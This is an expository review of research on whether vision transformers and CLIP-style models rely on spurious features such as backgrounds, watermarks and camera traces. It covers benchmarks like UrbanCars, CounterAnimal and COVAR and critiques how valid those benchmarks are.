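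$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \; \text{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

This is called zero-shot classification. It uses no fine-tuning data where researchers could introduce a bias, so any reliance on a spurious feature comes from pre-training. Google's SigLIP is similar to CLIP but uses a different training loss. Meta's DINO models are trained without captions or labels.

Scores on the older shift tests have risen with scale. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained *DINOv3*, a ViT with 7 billion parameters. It beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by about 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, and was the most robust of the compared models on ImageNet-C. The ObjectNet gain is the most relevant to spurious features because that dataset shows objects against unusual backgrounds, among other changes.

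A high score on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence of robustness than it used to be, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and a model trained on it has already seen most of the test's corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even in LAION, a family of web datasets with up to 5 billion captioned pictures. They applied the distortions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, and tested 58 models. The table shows the accuracy of a very large ViT trained on 2 billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet, before and after further training on the distortions themselves.

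| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other pictures on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
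| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The model got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, so the new distortions lowered its accuracy considerably. The scores after further training show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information for a model to do much better.

Nineteen volunteers who classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory also found them hard. The best models matched or beat the best volunteers on most distortions, and were far ahead on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. A few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed models on such tests.

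This is good evidence that scale helps with perturbations, but LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, preserves the usual link between objects and backgrounds. Li, Klein and colleagues think the best models very probably get some of their high scores by using background pixels.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

To find out whether scale removes a spurious correlation, it helps to ask separately whether the pre-training data contained the correlation, whether the encoder represents the spurious feature, and whether the classifier uses that feature to choose a label. An encoder needs to represent the sea to recognise a seascape, so this representation is not necessarily a flaw. It becomes a problem when the classifier uses the sea to decide what kind of bird is in an image.

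Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a case relevant to all three. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. The researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture. A model that uses the watermark as a sign of cartons should then recognise more of the real cartons.

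| Model | Pre-training or training data | Accuracy lost over all classes | Accuracy gained on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.2 points | 34 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pictures | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion pictures | 3.6 points | 16 points |

The two ImageNet models show that a model can be much better at one kind of robustness without being much better at the other. Writing across the pictures hurt the ViT far less than the CNN, but the ViT's gain on cartons was almost as large as the CNN's. ImageNet has only about 50 validation pictures per class, so 6 points is three pictures.

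Web-scale training reduced the gain on cartons but did not eliminate it. The researchers also found cartons with watermarks in LAION, which may explain why the gain remained. Going from 400 million to 2 billion pictures did not reduce it further, although the difference between 12 and 16 points is only two pictures.

### UrbanCars and two spurious features at once

Most pictures contain several possible spurious features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study two together. Each picture shows a car in the middle of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. Both the background and the object can be either urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or rural (a forest road, a cow).

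In the training set, the background and the object each agree with the car in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other. Both agree with the car in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, and both conflict with it in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object equally often.

A ResNet-50 with standard training had 97.6% accuracy when the test groups were weighted as in training. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted with the car's class and by 11.2 points when only the accompanying object did. It fell by 69.2 points when both conflicted, far more than the sum of the two separate drops. This can happen because the car and one helpful cue may together outweigh a single misleading cue, but the car alone may not outweigh two.

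A remedy is also harder to judge when there are two spurious features, because suppressing one can increase reliance on the other. One version of Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, reduced the loss from a conflicting background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a conflicting object to 13.3. The features can also differ in strength. In the ImageNet-9 experiments in *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models relied more on backgrounds than on added watermarks.

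### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran the largest test of whether scale removes reliance on spurious correlations. They tested 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were trained on 24 datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars and CelebA, where gender is CelebA's only spurious feature.

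No model was trained on the UrbanCars images, so the 95% correlation in the UrbanCars training set did not affect the results. The test measures whether a model had already learned from web data to associate sedans with streets and hydrants, and pickups with fields and cows. The class descriptions named types of car, such as "a photo of a sedan car" or "a photo of a pickup car", to avoid naming the background.

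The next table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means no consistent relation.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

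Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but size made no detectable difference on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

Larger models often have better training data too, so these correlations cannot isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of ViTs that differed in size but shared the same family, training data, resolution and patch size. Pairing each model with every larger one in its set gives 26 comparisons.

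| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change with a larger model | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |
| Comparisons with a gain | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Comparisons with a loss | 1 | 16 | 13 |

The comparisons give no sign that size helps on either test of spurious features, including CelebA, where the simple correlation had suggested it might. They are weaker evidence that size hurts, because gains and losses on UrbanCars were almost equally common and scores varied widely within a single set of models. For example, four CLIP models trained on the same 2 billion LAION images scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest.

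The average loss also depends heavily on one group of models. Nine of the 26 comparisons involve SigLIP or its successor, SigLIP 2. On average, the larger model lost 14.9 points in these nine and gained 1.5 in the other 17. The comparisons within a set reuse the same models, so together they provide less evidence than 26 independent comparisons would.

Random selection of test pictures cannot explain the biggest swings. Most of the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests groups of about 125 pictures, with a standard error of at most 4.5 points. The class descriptions may explain more. Zero-shot classification has no training step that sets the boundary between urban and country cars. If a model's vectors happen to lie slightly closer to the words for one kind of car, it will mislabel many cars of the other kind on any background. With 80 different phrasings, the correlation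 between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, so the main conclusion holds, but the exact figures depend on the wording.

### Why a better model can still be misled

Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars pictures by which features conflicted with the car and measured how well size predicted accuracy on each subset.

| Features that conflict with the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
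|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context is right and becomes unreliable when several parts of it are wrong. This could work as in the following invented example. A picture shows a car, a background and a small object at the edge. The background and the object each add to the score for the right answer if they agree with the car and subtract from it if they conflict, and the model answers correctly if the total is positive. In a small model, which barely recognises the object, the car counts for 0.6, the background for 0.4 and the object for 0.1. In a larger model, which recognises everything better, the values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5.

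| Features that conflict with the car | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Background only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Object only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The larger model does at least as well in the first three rows, but gets the last one wrong because it now detects the cow. The real models did not follow this pattern exactly, since larger ones were still slightly more accurate on average when both features conflicted. The example still shows why better general recognition does not necessarily raise the worst group's score.

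More training data helped more consistently, with a correlation of at least 0.50 in every row of the results. This is consistent with the idea that more web images bring more exceptions, but the study did not count how often pickups appear in cities or beside hydrants in any of the 24 datasets. It tested whether classifiers use the spurious features, not whether the pre-training data contained the same correlations.

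### Selecting the training data

Sarridis and colleagues also found large differences between datasets of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but that claim is too strong because the two datasets were also used to train different kinds of model.

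The comparison between CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from the same kind of web data, is less favourable. Models trained on the filtered set were 23 points more accurate on ImageNet and 28 points more accurate on CelebA's worst group, but on UrbanCars models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0%. Filters usually keep pictures that match their captions well. A pickup in a field matches the caption "pickup", so there is no reason to expect such a filter to remove the link between pickups and fields.

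In seven matched pairs, increasing the patch size from 16×16 to 32×32 lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points, but on CelebA the same change raised it by 1.6 points. The UrbanCars result resembles Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that ViTs with larger patches did worse on corrupted images.

### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features, unlike a watermark or a cow, are practically invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that a camera and later processing leave in a picture's pixels. These traces depend on settings such as aperture, exposure time and JPEG compression strength.

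Camera and JPEG settings correlate with what a picture shows. Among about 40 million LAION pictures that came with camera data, those with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. JPEG settings correlate with object class in ImageNet, and more strongly in ImageNet-21k.

The researchers measured separately whether an encoder represents these traces and whether they interfere with recognition. For the first, they trained a linear classifier to read the camera or compression settings from the encoder's output. For the second, they classified each test picture by the labels of the most similar training pictures. In one version, the test picture shared its JPEG settings with pictures of its own class, and in the other with pictures of different classes. If the settings had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both.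 They define the effect as

$$\Delta_p = |A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|$$

where the two terms are the accuracies in the two versions.

ViTs, Swins and ConvNeXts pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive on both measures than those pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet. Pre-training on the larger dataset had improved results on Waterbirds, so it can reduce reliance on one spurious feature while increasing reliance on another.

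To test whether the correlation was the cause, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training pictures so that each class had its own typical JPEG settings, and varied the strength of this link. The stronger the link, the more a ResNet-50 relied on compression traces. It also became more sensitive to resizing, which they had not linked to the classes. From LAION, they selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with weak, natural and strong links between topic and camera settings. When the link was stronger, camera differences again interfered more with the trained encoders. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data cannot explain this result.

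These experiments cover all three questions more fully than the other studies do, although the test of use relies on a specially arranged classifier rather than ordinary predictions. They also link the two kinds of robustness. Adding a linear layer to existing encoders and training it to hide the JPEG settings improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in many cases. The encoders that had been most sensitive improved most, but the layer sometimes hurt DINOv2. Part of the gain on ImageNet-C may come from handling compression better, since JPEG compression is one of its corruptions, but this explains the gains on paintings and sketches less well.

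### The same ViT with different training

The DINO models were less sensitive to camera traces than the others, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the amount of data. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared three ViT-B/16 models: one trained on labels, one trained with DINO, and one trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

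The researchers removed one of the 196 patches at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the right label fell. Since a ViT accepts any number of patches, they could leave a patch out entirely instead of painting it black. They then divided the largest fall caused by a patch outside the box around the object by the largest fall caused by one inside it:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i \in \text{outside}} \Delta_i}{\max_{i \in \text{inside}} \Delta_i}$$

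Here $\Delta_i$ is the fall in confidence after removing patch $i$. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lay outside the box. On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the average was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. All three models had the same architecture, so model size cannot explain the difference.

The measure concerns which parts of a picture the classifier uses, but a region outside the box is not always spurious. Kang and colleagues found that some boxes covered only part of the object. Removing single patches also detects small spurious features better than large ones. Removing one patch can change the answer if the feature is a watermark that fills only a few patches, but a forest may fill a hundred, and the other 99 would still show it. DINO's low score is therefore better evidence that it ignores small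 misleading details than that it ignores backgrounds.

### Removing half the patches from CLIP

Large ViTs need a lot of computation, which token pruning reduces by discarding some patches along the way. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested how this affects worst-group accuracy. They kept 128 of the 256 patches in a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION images, choosing them in several ways.

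| Patches kept | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 50.8% | 22.8% | 79.6% |
| Those with the most attention (FastV) | 59.3% | 26.2% | 75.6% |
| Those most similar to the class description | 18.5% | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| Those on the object, after blacking out the background | 67.3% | 40.3% | 64.7% |

Blacking out the background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.5 points and average accuracy by 2.5 points, so relying on the background had hurt the full model's accuracy. The same method made results worse on CelebA, where the spurious feature is visible in the face. Across eight datasets, pruning by attention changed worst-group accuracy little on average, while blacking out the background lowered it by 31.6% in relative terms.

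Zawish and Davy attribute the Waterbirds result to what the encoder represents. They report that background patches match "a photo of a bird" better than patches of the bird itself. But their procedure partly builds in this result, because it divides each picture into regions automatically and, for datasets with a spurious background, treats the region that matches the text least as the object. The third row of the table is more convincing because that method never separates object from background. Keeping the patches that best matched the text cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 18.5%, as one would expect if many of those patches showed water or trees.

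The UrbanCars column is harder to interpret. The full model's average accuracy there was only 51.2%, and guessing at random between the two kinds of car would score about 50% in every group. A rise from 22.8% to 40.3% on the worst group therefore does not show that the model got better at recognising cars. Sarridis and colleagues measured 72.8% on the worst group, not 22.8%, for what appears to be the same model. This 50-point gap most likely arose because the two studies described the classes in different words, and it is larger than any change from model size in the matched comparisons.

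## How far can the tests for spurious correlations be trusted?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the scores Yang and colleagues had published for 22 training methods across benchmarks (datasets paired with a score for ranking methods). Last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but was second to last on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in settings such as grass, rock and water. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The methods' scores varied about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement did not arise because one benchmark had become too easy.

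### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- Standard training does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracy over the groups.
- Different training methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
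- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. For each benchmark, they train the same network twice, once in the standard way ($M_{ERM}$) and once with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size ($M_{RW}$), which removes most of the reward for using the spurious feature. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

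$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation is a main reason the worst group is hard. The strength of the correlation alone would not show this, because a network can't exploit a background of pure noise, however well it matches the label. On altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the correlation was stronger or when noise covered the bird, and fell when noise covered the background.

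To score convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlate the methods' scores on one benchmark with their scores on each of the others. They then fit a line to measure how fast the correlation falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A convergent validity score of 0.41 means the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
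|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9, original pictures | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
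| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

They conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements, and that Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fail the third. This version of ImageNet-9 has no background labels and doesn't use the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures. It is therefore unsuitable for ranking methods by worst-group accuracy, but its failure doesn't discredit the background gap, which is the difference in accuracy between those two sets of pictures.

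Bell and colleagues built the Animals vs. Plants dataset as a check on the tests. Its groups are pictures from Asia and Europe, and a classifier on pre-trained features could not tell the continents apart, so there was no spurious feature to exploit. The dataset still passed the first two requirements, so those requirements can't distinguish a spurious correlation from other causes of uneven accuracy. Whether a dataset passes is also partly a matter of judgement, because the paper sets no cut-offs. MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.95 points, and ImageNet-9 fails it with 2.16.

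$K$ is −0.47 for NICO++, so reweighting the groups did not help with its worst group. Something other than the spurious correlation makes that group hard, which would explain why a method that works well on Waterbirds did badly there.

### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. They compared the chosen method with always using GroupDRO, which had the highest average over all benchmarks, and with always using ReSample, which draws images from small groups more often and had the highest average over the valid benchmarks. The chosen method was the best of the three, or tied for best, on five of the eight datasets.

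Averaged over the eight datasets, however, the advice raised worst-group accuracy by only about 0.3 points compared with always using GroupDRO, and lowered it by 0.5 points compared with always using ReSample. Most of that loss came from MetaShift, where the advice led to a method that scored 72.3% while ReSample scored 80.0%. The closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, but it was not very close, with a $K$ of 0.80 against 0.18. Looking for a similar benchmark makes sense, but it may not help when none is really similar. GroupDRO and simple reweighting or resampling did consistently well across benchmarks, so they are safer first choices.

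$K$ also depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for all the image datasets. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k does much better on the worst group of Waterbirds with standard training, so reweighting would probably help it less and $K$ would be lower. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, and $K$ becomes less reliable when many of them are wrong.

### Methods from separate research traditions

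Researchers in robust optimisation and in explainable AI have both developed ways to correct models that rely on spurious features, but they mostly cite and compare methods from their own field. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five methods from the two fields on the same biased networks. GroupDRO and last-layer retraining came from robust optimisation. The other three came from explainable AI:

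- P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters training images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

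The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on four of the nine dataset versions. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Follicles contains microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining |
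|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| CelebA hair colour, one minority group | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, one minority group | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups on six of the nine versions, and Delzer and Bender conclude that the methods from explainable AI generally did better. But they could not find out why CFKD lowered accuracy on the worst group in Camelyon17. On Follicles, last-layer retraining's lead of 70.8% to 66.7% could come from a single image, since those figures are 17 and 16 out of 24.

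The conditions also favoured CFKD. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the bias, and it supplied information the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the training set, although its inventors recommend new ones. On all versions except Follicles, it had only 32 images, and the network usually labelled all of them correctly already, so there was little error to learn from. Both authors have also published work on CFKD. These points don't invalidate the results, but they limit what the ranking shows about other settings.

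All the networks were ResNet-18s without pre-training. Except for Follicles, the training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. The validation sets had two images per minority group, so accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A pre-trained ViT with hundreds of counterexamples might produce a different ranking.

### Unusual backgrounds or harder photographs?

Even a benchmark that ranks models consistently may not measure reliance on spurious features. CounterAnimal is a disputed example. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) introduced it because most existing tests targeted ImageNet's spurious features, which may differ from those that CLIP models learn from the web.

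They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 and kept the 45 classes in which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which this model did best, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it did worst. For example, the model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% on snow (the easy group) and 70.9% on grass (the hard group).

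| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | CLIP, LAION, 400 million pictures | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION, 2 billion pictures | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | CLIP, LAION, 2 billion pictures | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, 2 billion filtered pictures | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points |
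| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models rely on these backgrounds and that ImageNet models are more robust to them. But they chose the hard groups by accuracy, and accuracy can be lower on images with a particular background for many reasons besides the background itself. For example, the easy flamingos stand in water, while the hard ones appear against the sky, where they are presumably flying and have a different outline.

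Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes for a CLIP ViT-B/16. They group an image's patches into clusters with similar vectors. To map the regions that supported the answer, they block attention to one cluster at a time in every layer and record how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. They then outline the foreground objects with another model and use the overlap with the map to classify each error as driven by the foreground or the background. For foreground errors, they use GPT-4o to judge whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do. If so, they count the error as fine-grained confusion.

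The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the total in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, while fine-grained confusion accounted for 60.4% of errors across both groups. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the drop in accuracy is mostly due to factors other than the background, such as viewpoint, scale and similar-looking species.

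Background-driven errors made up a similar share of all errors in both groups, but the hard group had more errors in total. They therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs (0.321 × 0.0623) and 3.4% of the hard ones (0.466 × 0.0726). This increase accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points by which the error rate rose.

That figure is probably too low, because one error can have both causes. Suppose a jaguar's coat adds 10 to the score for "jaguar" and 9.5 to the score for "cheetah", and open grassland adds 1 to "cheetah" only. The model then answers "cheetah", by 10.5 to 10. Most of the support for that answer comes from the animal, and the two species look alike, so the method would count the error as fine-grained confusion. But without the grassland, the model would have answered correctly. The outlines also include other foreground objects, so the method would not count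 a misleading bucket beside an animal as background.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) provides separate evidence by masking out the background before classification. If the background caused the whole drop, masking it should close the gap between the easy and hard groups. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without masking. The background therefore can't be the only cause, at least for these models.

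Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their results contain a partial answer. They had removed photographs in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame, which should have reduced differences in scale. The models in the last two rows of the table also have the same design and equal accuracy on the easy group, yet the CLIP model lost 4.4 points more than the ImageNet model, so something about the hard photographs was especially difficult for CLIP. It need not be the background, because the groups were chosen by a CLIP model's accuracy and so could reflect any kind of mistake that CLIP models tend to share.

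They also planted a correlation between object class and background colour in another dataset and found that fine-tuning with CLIP's training objective was not usefully more robust than ordinary training with labels. This supports their view that CLIP can learn spurious correlations, but it doesn't establish how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from such correlations.

The early ViT studies made it easy to mistake success on damaged or unfamiliar images for evidence that a model ignores spurious features. CounterAnimal carries the opposite risk, because a model that has trouble recognizing flying flamingos or telling similar species apart can appear to rely on backgrounds. Larger models may be better at telling similar animals apart, which may help explain why larger CLIP models did better on CounterAnimal while Sarridis and colleagues found no benefit from size on UrbanCars. Researchers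 still use CounterAnimal's groups to test the effect of common and uncommon backgrounds, as in *SwordBench* (2026).

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object on 20 different backgrounds, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each by changing the object's scale or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping the picture.

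The next table shows results for five of the 18 CLIP-type models tested. "Background" is the percentage of a model's errors that the attention method attributed to the background.

| Model and training data | New background: accuracy | Background | Viewpoint also changed: accuracy | Background | Object also smaller: accuracy | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
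| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 32.2 | 17.1 | 30.1 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Changing the viewpoint or scale lowered accuracy the most. Changing the viewpoint barely affected the share of errors due to the background, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the resulting drop in accuracy as a general lack of robustness rather than reliance on spurious features. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors in most models. These errors then outnumbered fine-grained confusions in 14 of the 18 models, whereas fine-grained confusions were more common in 17 models when only the background changed.

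As with CounterAnimal, a stable share can hide an increase in background-driven errors. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, these errors affected 5.9% of the pictures with new backgrounds, 11.9% of those that also had a new viewpoint, and 20.4% of those with a smaller object. The background apparently influences the answer more when an object is harder to recognise, so a perturbation can expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature.

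Model size made little difference to the background's share of errors. Among the LAION-2B models, that share was 16.9% for ViT-L/14 and 17.8% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Agarwal and colleagues also report that smaller patches consistently reduce background reliance, but this doesn't hold in every comparison. On new backgrounds, the OpenAI ViT-B/32 had a slightly lower share (14.0%) than the ViT-B/16 (15.6%), which has smaller patches.

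New backgrounds lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Not all of this drop reflects reliance on the old backgrounds. Editing may have damaged some objects, and the comparison has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, in which an edited picture keeps a typical background. COVAR also places every class on every background, including great white sharks in living rooms. A model might fail on such a picture because the scene is strange, even if it has never learned to associate living rooms with a particular class.

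### What the benchmarks leave out

Comparing pasted pictures with each other controls for traces of editing, but it doesn't show how often misleading backgrounds cause errors in ordinary photographs. Models behave almost identically on Waterbirds and Citybirds, which suggests that the results don't depend on lakes and forests in particular. This similarity is weaker evidence about natural pictures, since both datasets use the same pasting method and group sizes.

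Benchmarks also usually divide a spurious feature into two values, although many features vary continuously. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets groups images by whether a watermark's opacity is above or below 50%. Two almost identical watermarks can therefore fall into different groups, while each group's accuracy averages over fainter and stronger ones. In CelebA, annotators had to assign each person one of two genders based on appearance. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it reinforces views of gender that could harm people who don't fit them.

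Worst-group accuracy can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if someone has labelled that feature. Delzer and Bender used a clustering tool to look for the known spurious feature in Camelyon17, the colour cast of each hospital's images, but the tool picked out a black bar that covered part of some images and appeared in only one class. In CelebA it often grouped portraits by background colour rather than gender. A model could do equally well on every labelled group and still use one of these features. Delzer and Bender's datasets each had one designated spurious feature, as most benchmarks do, but experiments on UrbanCars have shown that two together can lower accuracy far more than either alone.

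### Judging a model step by step

Suppose a plant clinic fine-tunes a ViT to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones. Staff photographed most of the diseased leaves on a white laboratory table and most of the healthy ones in the field. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The clinic starts by listing everything else that differs between the two classes in its training pictures. The background is an obvious candidate, and staff remember placing a ruler beside many diseased leaves. Automated searches can suggest more. *From What to How* (2025) describes a search for internal components of CLIP models that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of a class. People inspected the results and found more than 220 failures. Only some involved spurious visual cues, while others came from ambiguous class names, such as "crane", or from writing in the picture. Someone therefore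 has to check each suggestion.

Next, the clinic collects 400 new test pictures for each combination of leaf and background. It measures accuracy on the clean pictures, then applies the same blur to all of them and measures it again.

| Group | Share of training set | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, table | 45% | 96% | 90% |
| Diseased, field | 5% | 68% | 55% |
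| Healthy, field | 45% | 95% | 93% |
| Healthy, table | 5% | 87% | 80% |
| Average, training proportions | | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Average, equal groups | | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Worst group | | 68% | 55% |

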